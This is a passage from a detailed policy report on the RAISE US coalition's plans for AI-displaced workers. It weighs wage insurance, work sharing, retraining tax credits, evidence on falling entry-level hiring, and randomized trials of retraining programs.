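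### What coalition members do

RAISE US brought employers into the design work because companies that use AI can see early which jobs are changing. Together they plan pilots to retrain and move workers within a company, connect displaced workers to jobs elsewhere, and prepare people for new careers. RAISE US also plans to give technical help to companies that want to keep workers as AI changes their roles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The launch release doesn't name the companies that will host pilots or give the number of workers who will take part.

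Some members could contribute data, research or contacts as well as their names. ADP runs payroll and other workforce services for more than 1.1 million clients, so it could probably spot a fall in hiring for a particular job well before a state agency does. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, is a lead partner and will analyze how AI changes jobs and skills. The Business Roundtable, also a partner, can reach the chief executives of many companies that haven't joined.

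A company gives up very little by publicly supporting RAISE US. When Walmart joined in October, Julie Gehrki, the president of its foundation, predicted that AI would work out best for employers that "bring their people with them." Nobody could hold Walmart to that statement. Public support may still help in state capitols, because legislators are more likely to vote for a new program if large local employers ask for it.

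The light terms probably made it easier to recruit so many competitors, since few chief executives would promise to protect jobs when they don't know what AI will be able to do in two years. RAISE US could still ask for more without requiring that promise. For example, each member could publish how many people's jobs it eliminated in a year and how many of those people it moved to other jobs. This wouldn't prevent layoffs, but it would show whether the companies that champion redeployment practice it.

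### Apprenticeships and training providers

RAISE US is building a national platform to expand apprenticeships and other earn-and-learn programs, starting with fields such as health care and advanced manufacturing. It wants to bring employers, colleges, workforce organizations and state leaders together so that companies don't each have to build a program from scratch. Bank of America, the main corporate sponsor of the manufacturing part, will also use its employer contacts. The launch release gives no budget, number of places or starting date.

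In September, the bank also announced that it would hire 1,000 more apprentices and invest $150 million in workforce development (Compton, 2026, *Bank of America to hire 1,000 more apprentices*). The announcement does not clearly tie that money to RAISE US, so it should not count toward the manufacturing initiative.

The U.S. Department of Labor already has a $35.8 million fund to pay employers that start, expand or join registered apprenticeships in advanced manufacturing. It designed the fund with Arkansas, one of RAISE US's partner states. If the fund supported 10,000 apprentices, it would provide about $3,600 for each, a small part of what a manufacturer spends on an apprentice's wages and a senior worker's time. RAISE US would therefore add most by helping with what the federal money doesn't cover well, such as organizing small companies that can't run a program alone.

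RAISE US also plans to invest in established and new training providers. Their courses should fill gaps that states and employers have identified, and RAISE US intends to judge them by graduates' employment, earnings and advancement. The launch release calls the money "flexible capital", which could mean grants, loans or payment by results. Under payment by results, a small provider would have to cover its costs for months before it learned whether its graduates had found work.

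### The Policy Lab and the meeting at Brown

The Policy Lab, which does not accept corporate money, will work with academic researchers on wage insurance, short-time compensation and incentives for employers. Brown University's Watson School of International and Public Affairs will do much of the measuring with Opportunity Insights, a research group that studies economic mobility. The Watson School has set up its own Workforce Development Policy Lab for this kind of research, separate from the RAISE US lab. Its researchers will link people in a program to their federal tax records and compare their earnings with those of "digital twins", workers who didn't take part but match them on age, gender, race and ethnicity, location and past earnings. They can search for matches among 170 million American workers.

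John Friedman, the Watson School's dean, says this kind of matching gives results very close to those of randomized trials, faster and at lower cost. It should work reasonably well for training courses that many people could have taken. It is riskier for redeployment, because a company will tend to retrain the people it most wants to keep. The workers matched with them may have earned the same salaries as they did for ten years without being as good at their jobs, and that difference doesn't appear in tax records. Where possible, RAISE US should choose participants by lottery.

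The evaluators also have close ties to RAISE US. Friedman sits on its advisory board, and Raimondo is a senior fellow at the Watson School for 2026–27. Publishing the plan for each study before the results come in would be sensible, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

RAISE US held its meeting at Brown on Monday, October 26, 2026. Allen's account lists the groups that attended but no decisions. In a public talk at the university that day, Raimondo described the method as piloting ideas, measuring what works and then expanding it. "My view is nobody has the answer, including me," she said, according to Brown University's *Gina Raimondo shares economic insights during talk at Brown* (2026).

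In the same talk, Raimondo said she had raised "a quarter of a billion dollars", about a third of the total RAISE US announced three days later. She may have meant cash received or may have misspoken. Brown's excerpts don't explain the difference.

### Wage insurance

People who lose a long-held job often have to accept lower pay in the next one. *Wage insurance* (2024), a summary of recent university research, explains that the loss can be especially severe for those with specialized skills and many years of service. Unemployment insurance doesn't make up for the lower pay, because benefits generally stop when someone returns to full-time work. Wage insurance starts at that point. The Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program* classes it as social insurance rather than an income transfer, which means the payment depends on how much pay the worker has lost, not on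 whether the household is poor.

The United States has tried this nationally, but only for a narrow group. Congress added wage insurance in 2002 to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. In its final form, the rules were:

- The program paid half the difference between the old pay and the new for up to two years.
- The worker had to be at least 50 years old.
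- The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.
- One person could receive no more than $10,000 in total.

The Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let the program's authorization lapse.

If a 55-year-old who earned $48,000 finds a new job at $38,000, the program pays half of the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year. The worker has $43,000 in each of the first two years and $38,000 after that. The payments total $10,000, which is the maximum.

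The supplement also gives an unemployed person more reason to accept a lower-paying job. Without it, this worker might turn down the $38,000 job and spend months looking for something closer to $48,000. The supplement temporarily raises the worker's income from that job to $43,000, and the worker can keep looking for a better one while employed.

The best evidence that people respond this way comes from the program's age limit. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared trade-displaced workers old enough to qualify with similar workers slightly too young. Workers aged 51 and 49 have similar prospects, so a gap between the two groups is probably due to the insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. These results are reassuring because a subsidy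 for accepting lower pay could have trapped people in bad jobs.

Hyman and colleagues also estimated that the program paid for itself. This is plausible if the effect on job search is large enough. Suppose a worker receives $500 a week in unemployment benefits and returns to work 20 weeks sooner because of wage insurance. The government saves $10,000 in benefits, as much as the largest possible supplement, and collects taxes on the new wages. But it also has to pay people who would have taken the same job on the same day anyway, with no offsetting savings.

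Older research is less encouraging. Studies of Canadian and German schemes found no big effect on how quickly people went back to work, according to the Financial Times column *What if the government insured you against a pay cut?*, which also notes critics' complaints about the cost. The Canadian result deserves some weight because it came from a randomized trial that offered 75 percent of lost earnings for up to two years, which was more generous than the American offer. The American study is newer and well designed, but it covers people around 50 who had lost their jobs to trade, so we can't tell from it how a 30-year-old accountant would respond.

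The old federal rules would also exclude many of the people RAISE US is worried about. An office worker whose salary falls from $110,000 to $75,000 would get nothing because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit. Without that limit, the worker would receive half the difference, at a rate of $17,500 a year, and reach the $10,000 maximum in about seven months. Workers below the minimum age would get nothing at any salary. In 2016 President Obama proposed dropping the age requirement and covering people who had lost jobs for reasons other than trade, but he kept the $50,000 and $10,000 limits, and Congress didn't pass the plan.

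A new version also shouldn't require proof that AI caused the layoff. Under the trade program, the Labor Department investigated whether a group of workers had lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. Proving that a company cut its billing department because of AI rather than weak sales would be much harder, and most companies would have little reason to help. Covering anyone who loses a long-held job would be simpler, though it would cost more.

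RAISE US hopes to offer wage insurance in states other than Maryland but hasn't announced which. It could afford a pilot. If 1,000 people each received the old maximum of $10,000, the payments would total $10 million, a modest part of its planned annual spending. RAISE US would need to tell people about the offer while they were still looking for work, since a supplement they discover afterward can't affect which job they take. Reaching them in time would be difficult. Many people who qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits never apply, because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

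The main weakness of wage insurance is that it only helps people who find a job. If AI reduced the total number of jobs, the supplement could get one applicant hired ahead of another without increasing employment. Anthropic seems to see the policy similarly. In its policy framework, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and easier occupational licensing for a less severe rise in unemployment, according to Work Shift's *Economic Stabilizers*. Anthropic also warns in the framework that AI would probably act as a "general substitute" for labor, in which case there might be too few jobs for wage insurance to help much.

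### Short-time compensation

Short-time compensation, also known as work sharing, is meant to prevent layoffs. A company with less work cuts everybody's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the state pays each worker a share of the unemployment benefit that matches the cut in hours. The think tank CEPR (2012), writing when Congress had just passed new support for these programs, explained that the company keeps its trained employees and avoids the cost of hiring and training new ones when business recovers.

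For example, a worker who earns $1,000 a week might qualify for $500 a week in benefits if unemployed. If the company cuts the worker's hours by 20 percent, wages fall to $800, and the state adds 20 percent of the full benefit, or $100. The worker receives $900 before tax, which is 10 percent less pay for one day less work each week.

For a team of five such workers, a 20 percent cut in hours saves the company as much in wages as one layoff:

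| Each week | One of five workers loses their job | All five work 20 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| Wages the company pays | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Benefits the state pays | $500 | $500 |
| Total income of the five workers | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Income of the worst-off worker | $500 | $900 |

The totals are the same, but short-time compensation spreads the loss, and nobody has to look for a job in a weak market. It costs the company somewhat more than the table shows, because federal law generally requires the company to maintain health and retirement benefits for everyone in the program.

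American employers rarely use short-time work. More than half the states have a program, including Arkansas, Connecticut and Maryland, but even in the spring and summer of 2020 these programs covered only a percent or two of the people on unemployment benefits. In Germany, where short-time work is a normal response to a downturn, about 6 million people were on it in April 2020. Many American employers have never heard of the option. To use it, an employer must file a plan with the state, and its unemployment insurance taxes may rise afterward, while a layoff is quick and familiar.

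There is also little American evidence on what the programs achieve. Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2022) listed basic open questions, including which employers take part, whether the program prevents layoffs and hardship, and which features would attract more companies. It proposed a single federal program, which would give every state the same rules and make the option better known. RAISE US could help find out which features attract companies, because its coalition includes dozens of large employers. For example, it could test whether companies are more likely to join if the paperwork is handled for them.

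The strongest research on jobs comes from Europe. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's program during and after the 2008 financial crisis by comparing eligible companies with similar ones that the rules left out. Eligible companies cut hours and kept more people on the payroll, so the program saved jobs at first. But after the payments ended, workers were no better off in the long run. Less productive companies were also more likely to use the program, which slowed their workers' movement to more productive ones.

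Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found a similar split in France. Short-time work saved jobs at companies whose sales had collapsed, but other companies collected the subsidy for cutting hours at jobs that were never in danger. Together, the two studies suggest the policy works best for a company with a severe but temporary problem.

But if AI takes over most of a claims processor's tasks, the work won't come back in six months, and shorter hours only postpone the layoff. The free time still has some value if the worker uses it to prepare for another job. Federal law allows people on short-time compensation to take approved training, and one day a week for 26 weeks comes to about 208 hours, enough for a substantial short course. RAISE US hasn't said whether its pilot will include training, but a pilot without it would be hard to justify for workers whose jobs AI is replacing.

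### Tax incentives to retrain and redeploy

In response to the complaint that layoffs are too easy, Raimondo wants states to reward companies that redeploy workers. The most obvious reward is a tax credit, which reduces a company's tax bill dollar for dollar. Boak reported that RAISE US was exploring changes to corporate taxes, and the Maryland governor's office expects it to design and pilot employer incentives in the state. Neither has described a specific credit.

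Even a fairly small credit of this kind can lead a company to retrain a worker instead of laying them off, if the two options cost about the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company no longer needs a worker in one department but has a vacancy in another. Retraining the worker would cost $20,000, including wages during the course, while severance pay and the cost of finding and training an outsider would come to $15,000. A credit for 30 percent of the retraining cost, or $6,000, would reduce that cost to $14,000, making it $1,000 cheaper to keep the worker.

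The credit has to be large enough to change a company's decision, though. Georgia's retraining credit has covered half of a company's direct training costs, up to $500 per course and $1,250 per employee a year. In the example above, a $1,250 credit would still leave retraining $3,750 more expensive than the layoff. A credit that small mostly goes to companies for short courses they would have bought anyway.

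The example also assumes that the company has a vacancy to fill. If AI lets a company eliminate a $60,000 job without filling another, the layoff saves $60,000 every year, and a single payment of $6,000 won't prevent it. A redeployment credit can influence whom a company picks for the jobs it still has, but it can do very little to change the number of jobs.

The other difficulty is that the state may pay companies for what they would have done anyway. Suppose 100 workers get retraining under the $6,000 credit, and their employers would have retrained 75 of them without it. The state spends $600,000 and gets 25 extra people retrained, at $24,000 each. The real share of extra retraining could easily be lower than 25 percent. Timothy Bartik of the Upjohn Institute reviewed the incentives that states offer companies to locate or expand there, and estimated that they change between 2 and 25 percent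 of the decisions they subsidize. At 2 percent, each extra person retrained in this example would cost the state $300,000.

Good evidence on state retraining credits is scarce, partly because tax records show which companies claimed the money but not what they would have done without it. A similar policy in the Netherlands gave companies an extra tax deduction for training employees aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that workers just over 40 got 15 to 20 percent more training than those just under 40, mostly because employers delayed courses until workers reached the qualifying age. The deduction therefore changed the timing of training more than the amount.

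A Michigan program did better with direct grants. Harry Holzer and three colleagues compared manufacturers that received state training grants in the late 1980s with others that had applied too late to get one. Training hours rose sharply in the year of the grant, and the companies wasted less material afterward, but the extra training didn't continue after the grant ended. The grants went to small and medium-sized manufacturers. They would probably change less at Amazon or Walmart, which can already afford to retrain their staff.

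According to Brown University, Raimondo made a similar point there about another tax break, saying that the companies building AI data centers "don't need tax breaks" because they are among the richest that have ever existed. Some of those companies fund RAISE US, and they could also claim a redeployment credit if it were open to every employer. A state could limit the credit to smaller companies, or to retraining beyond what a company did in earlier years. It could also hold back part of the money until the worker has spent a year in the new job, which would discourage companies from taking the credit and dismissing the worker a few months later.

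RAISE US could find out whether the proposed tax credit works without waiting for a legislature to enact it. It could offer companies grants worth as much as the credit and, if too many apply, choose the recipients by lottery. The companies not chosen would show how much retraining happens without the money, which is what a state most needs to know before it gives up the tax revenue.

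## Is AI already costing Americans jobs?

AI is probably already reducing the number of entry-level office jobs, but there is no sign that it has put large numbers of Americans out of work. Since late 2022, employment among young people in the occupations where AI can do the most has fallen well behind that of others their age, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI, since interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have had a similar effect.

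### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute published a report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote, because companies never hired them (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

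The researchers got this figure by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. So a little under half of the 1.5 million are jobs that used to exist. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued, and their number depends on which trend the researchers extend.

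The estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on which years set the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) extended the hiring patterns of 2010 to 2019 and got 2.3 million missing jobs in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists these industries as the core white-collar sectors. Starting the trend in 2005 gives slower growth and a smaller gap because it includes the deep recession of 2008 and 2009, while the 2010s were one long recovery. A difference in growth of less than half a percentage point a year adds 800,000 missing jobs by now. Neither trend is obviously right, and white-collar growth might have slowed anyway as more baby boomers retired.

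The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap, and that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may have contributed. Over-hiring is a good explanation for the fall that began in 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and few companies could have automated much. But correcting for over-hiring alone should have returned employment to its trend, not taken it well below. Axios suggested a sequence that fits the timing better, in which companies first cut back because they had hired too many people, then streamlined their work to manage with fewer, and by 2025 and 2026 were using AI, or expecting to use it, to keep their staff small. In that account, AI is a better explanation for the lack of recovery than for the initial job losses.

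The report's other main result is about entry-level jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy it hardly changed. This is a modest drop. An entry-level share that averaged 20 percent, for instance, would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since companies sometimes advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

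The "new bridges" in the title are routes between jobs that the researchers say AI is opening for people who can reach them. *Sidetracked* (Salerno, Sigelman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Burning Glass study, gives some idea of how much such routes might help. It analyzed 1.3 million career histories and found that nearly one in four mid-career professionals had stalled, with years of flat pay and no promotion. In the best case, learning the skills for a related job with better prospects could reduce the risk of stalling by 86 percent. But the stalled professionals had steady jobs, so the result doesn't show that someone without a job could make the same move.

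### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which compares occupations with high and low AI exposure. It uses payroll records from ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month in the main sample. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. Exposure is high for software developers, bookkeepers and receptionists, and low for cleaners and construction workers. A job with high exposure won't necessarily disappear. A company may even hire more people if AI makes each worker more productive and customers want much more of the product at a lower price.

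The authors ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group started with, the exposed group now has 89 and the other has 110. Since 89 is 19 percent less than 110, the authors put the shortfall at 19 percent. As with the missing office jobs, only about half of the gap is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

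The first version of the study, in August 2025, became known for a figure of 13 percent. That figure isn't comparable with the current 19 percent because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual companies. On the simpler measure the study now uses, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points, not six, in eleven months.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. The gap among young workers came from hiring, not a wave of layoffs. Young people in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, and that drop was no smaller than the one in jobs with little exposure.

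The study also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, which separate work people hand over to the model from work they do with its help. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. Where AI mostly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, although the result for these occupations was less clear in newer usage data. The fall was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. Both patterns make AI a more likely cause, because there is no particular reason for a general slowdown in office hiring to track how people use a chatbot.

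Government researchers have found similar problems among new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the most AI-exposed majors began their careers with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that graduates in computer science and related majors have faced a job market as hard as that of a major recession.

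### How much of this is due to AI?

In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause of the gap. Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many other ways. They employ more graduates, more of their work can be done from home, and they had an unusual boom during the pandemic.

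The authors tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in one respect but differed in AI exposure. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth, after each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
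| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the result, though the authors admit that their measure of rate sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The result also holds when computer occupations are excluded, and shrinks only slightly when technology companies are. This weakens the idea that the result merely reflects a slump in the technology industry, but Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, still considers the correction in technology hiring part of the explanation for recent graduates.

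Adjusting for education matters much more, cutting the gap in half, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as learning less while classrooms were closed. Or AI may be best at exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The paper treats the two estimates as the ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the estimated gap is 8 points, which is too imprecise to rule out no gap at all.

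Researchers also disagree about remote work. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the New York Fed estimate that it accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link with AI exposure weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that method as closely as they could on payroll records and still found a link.

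The decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic but have lost about 30 since mid-2020, leaving them about 17 points below where they started. They kept losing ground for more than three years after the pandemic gains were gone. Economists at the Cleveland Fed, cited in All4Ed (2026), found that college graduates' chances of finding a job had been falling for decades. AI may therefore have sped up a decline that was already under way.

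The ADP results also may not fully apply to the whole country, because the payroll sample overrepresents large companies and AI-exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. The results are close for professional services, information and finance, where the gap is above 20 points in both sources. They differ mostly for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence is therefore strongest for the kinds of offices that *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* is about, and 19 percent is probably too high for young workers in exposed jobs across the whole economy.

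### Why the overall numbers look calm

The Stanford researchers found that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a severe problem for them barely changes the total.

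The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks how quickly Americans move between occupations. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should fall. The lab's researchers found no such decline in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their June 2026 analysis also found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, and found that AI was changing the content of jobs more than eliminating them, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The mix of occupations was shifting about as it did when computers and the internet spread, though somewhat faster in the first months.

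The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford study. A measure that covers workers of all ages can easily miss a fall in hiring of 22-year-olds, and the Yale researchers see a growing difference between younger and older graduates that is consistent with an effect on early careers. Anthropic's own research, published in March 2026, similarly found slower hiring of young people into some exposed jobs but little effect on overall unemployment, according to McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*.

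A low unemployment rate is also easy to misread. The government calculates it from a monthly household survey, and Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that working out who is unemployed is difficult. A computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job counts as employed. The survey also includes too few young people in any one occupation to follow them reliably from month to month.

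Employers are keeping most of the people they have. EPI's *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026) found that layoffs fell slightly and hiring rose slightly in September, while people entering the job market still had a hard time. The Dallas Fed similarly reports that conditions are improving for established workers but getting worse for a less secure group that makes up 14 percent of the population and 61 percent of the unemployed. This is bad for beginners whatever the cause, because they depend most on new openings.

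AI might also affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with the biggest effect on low earners, and detected no change in employment. The Stanford study found nearly the reverse, with a large effect on young people's employment and little on base pay. The employment findings may be compatible, because Edlich and Slok studied whole occupations and could have missed a drop among beginners. If they are right about wages, the figure of 1.5 million missing jobs leaves out slower wage growth for people who are still employed.

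### How many people might have to change jobs

Estimates of future job changes are much larger than the losses so far. In September 2026, McKinsey projected that about 11 million American workers may need to change occupations. It estimated that one in seven of them, about 1.6 million people, could do so with little or no retraining. The remaining 9 million or more would need more help.

Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of AI disruption in the same month. Jassem (2026) reported on them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, with a headline that put the possible loss within four years. One in five of the roughly 32 million white-collar jobs given in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* would be more than 6 million, about four times the present shortfall.

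Today's small effects are of little use in judging such forecasts. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls findings from current data weak signals about the future, and AI has been improving faster than researchers can collect employment records. The forecasts also depend heavily on how quickly companies adopt AI and how many new jobs appear, and no one can yet predict either with much confidence.

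### The researchers' ties to RAISE US

Much of this research comes from people who work with RAISE US. The Burning Glass Institute is one of its lead partners, McKinsey has advised it for free, and Brynjolfsson sits on its advisory board. Brynjolfsson also served with Raimondo and Holcomb on a task force about AI and the workforce, whose members included an OpenAI executive, according to SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026). ADP, which supplied the payroll records for the Stanford study, gives money to both RAISE US and Brynjolfsson's lab.

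The tie matters most for *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, because RAISE US co-wrote it and is raising money to address the problem it measures. The Stanford study is less of a worry. Its first version came out ten months before RAISE US launched, and the latest prominently presents evidence that weakens its main finding. ADP can review the paper only to stop the release of confidential information. But outsiders can't download the payroll records to check the results, so the Census Bureau's research is especially useful. A second Census Bureau paper, by Tucker, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

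### What slow hiring means for retraining

Most help for displaced workers starts with a layoff, which shows who needs help and what they used to do. A graduate who can't find work has no employer to redeploy them and no hours for short-time compensation to protect. Wage insurance can't replace part of a salary they never had, and people with little work history generally don't qualify for unemployment benefits. So several of the policies RAISE US wants to test would do little for the group that has fallen furthest behind.

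Those policies would matter more if layoffs rose, and there are some early signs that they are rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the California Policy Lab found suggestive evidence in unemployment claims that AI-exposed workers with college degrees were losing their jobs at higher rates. It makes sense for RAISE US to test help for mid-career workers before many of them need it. But the 1.5 million missing jobs should not be presented as 1.5 million people waiting to retrain, because many of those jobs never existed and nobody can identify the people who would have filled them.

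Training young people for scarce jobs doesn't create more jobs, and neither does wage insurance. If 100 people apply for 80 openings, 20 won't get a job, however good their courses were. Lipson, whose paper is described in Work Shift, also warns that training alone can't make up for an AI-linked fall in entry-level hiring. A course helps more if it leads to an occupation where employers can't find enough people, or if it comes with a job that wouldn't otherwise exist.

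The kind of training also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers did better in those that rely on practice. This evidence is only suggestive, and the result for young workers is no longer clear after adjusting for education. If the pattern holds, a short classroom course may teach people what AI does best without giving them the experience they lack.

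Beginners usually get that experience by doing simple work such as entering data, drafting routine documents and answering common customer questions. Heck told a Senate committee that half of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure are "gateway" jobs, which lead from low-paid work to something better. AI can reduce the number of these jobs, and make those that remain less useful by taking over the tasks people used to learn from. A company that gives those tasks to AI may save money but find in ten years that it has few experienced people to promote.

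The parts of RAISE US's plan most relevant to young workers are therefore those that create a paid first job, such as apprenticeships and Maryland's service year. Even a well-run apprenticeship can teach skills that become obsolete, so RAISE US should favor employers who will change apprentices' tasks as AI improves and keep the apprentices on when they finish.

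## Does retraining help people who lose their jobs?

Retraining usually helps people who lose their jobs, but not by much. In randomized trials of American programs, an offer of training put two or three more people in every hundred into work and raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. A few programs that work with employers in one growing industry to train people have done several times better, but attempts to copy them have often failed. Most people in these studies were young or on low incomes, so the results are a weaker guide to how much retraining would help someone like a laid-off accountant.

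### Why a high job rate proves little

Training programs often report how many of their participants found work, but that number includes people who would have found work without the program, since most people who lose a job eventually find another. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that in 2023 about 70 percent of participants in the core WIOA programs had jobs two and four quarters after leaving. If 68 of every 100 participants would have found work anyway, the programs helped only two of them find it.

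Comparing participants with unemployed people who never signed up isn't much better. People who choose training may be more determined or have fewer problems at home, and providers may prefer applicants who look easy to place. Timing also makes the programs look more effective than they are, because people tend to enroll just after their earnings have collapsed, and many would earn more a year later anyway. Matching participants with similar people who didn't enroll, as Brown's researchers plan to do for RAISE US's pilots, can't fully correct for these problems.

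A randomized trial avoids this problem by using a lottery. Suppose 1,000 suitable people apply for a course. Researchers offer places to 500 of them, picked at random, and track the earnings of all 1,000. The two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody can measure, so any later difference in earnings comes from either the offer or chance.

Studies usually report the effect per person offered, which is the average difference between everyone offered a place, including those who didn't enroll, and everyone in the comparison group. If 350 of the 500 people offered a place enroll, and all 500 later earn an average of $21,000 a year while the comparison group earns $20,000, the effect per person offered is $1,000 a year. If the offer did nothing for the 150 who didn't enroll, the 350 who did gained an average of about $1,430 each. Researchers keep everyone in the average because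 people who enroll differ from people who don't, so dropping the second group would mean the lottery no longer ensured a fair comparison.

Some members of the comparison group find a course elsewhere, so a trial measures what a program adds to the help people could already get. A small effect doesn't necessarily mean the course taught people nothing.

### What 56 randomized trials found

The broadest recent look at this evidence is *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, which David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, completed in August 2026. It combines 56 randomized US studies and also considers European trials. It concludes that existing programs would likely fall short if AI displaced workers at scale. Anthropic, one of RAISE US's anchor partners, published the review. An AI company would probably prefer a finding that retraining can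 help the people its products displace, so Anthropic's interest doesn't seem to have shaped the main conclusion.

Pooling the trials helps because the effects are too small for most single trials to detect. With 500 people in each group and about 70 percent of them in work, chance can move the difference in job rates by five or six percentage points either way, so a true effect of two or three points would be easy to miss. Averaging 56 trials of that size would cut the margin of error to less than one point, if the true effect were the same in all of them. A pooled analysis normally gives more weight to more precise studies, such as a trial with 5,000 people rather than one with 200.

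The review uses 146 estimates from trials run since 1973, according to The Stochastic Parrot's automated summary, *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026). There are more estimates than trials because one trial can supply several, for instance for different years. Work Shift reported that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, extracted the results and each program's features from the studies.

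Offering people a place in a training program raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place, according to Anthropic. Work Shift gives slightly lower averages from the same review, about two points and $800. At those rates, offering training to a million unemployed people would lead to only 20,000 to 30,000 more of them having a job. Roodman and Massenkoff wrote that effects of this size "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate."

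Shiferaw, Dolfin and Streke (2024) also found modest average effects in a wider set of studies. They combined more than 1,800 estimates from 191 evaluations of programs for people with low incomes in the United States and Canada.

The trials in the Anthropic review mostly involved young and low-income job seekers, who trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. The review excluded apprenticeships, community colleges and high school vocational courses, two of which are central to RAISE US's plans. The $1,000 average is therefore a reasonable expectation for a stand-alone training course but a weak basis for predicting the effect of an apprenticeship.

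Results also vary widely around the average. Work Shift reported that an evaluation of Job Corps, a large federal program for young people, found essentially no impact, while a few of the best programs raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Luck will partly explain some of the highest results in any set of 56 trials, but it is a poor explanation for Per Scholas, a computer-training nonprofit in New York, because its program raised earnings in two separate trials.

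### How long the gains last, and what "break even" means

Retraining's effect on employment seems to shrink with time. For programs that consist mainly of training, The Stochastic Parrot estimates an effect of 2.8 percentage points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. One likely reason is that more people in the comparison group find work or take courses of their own.

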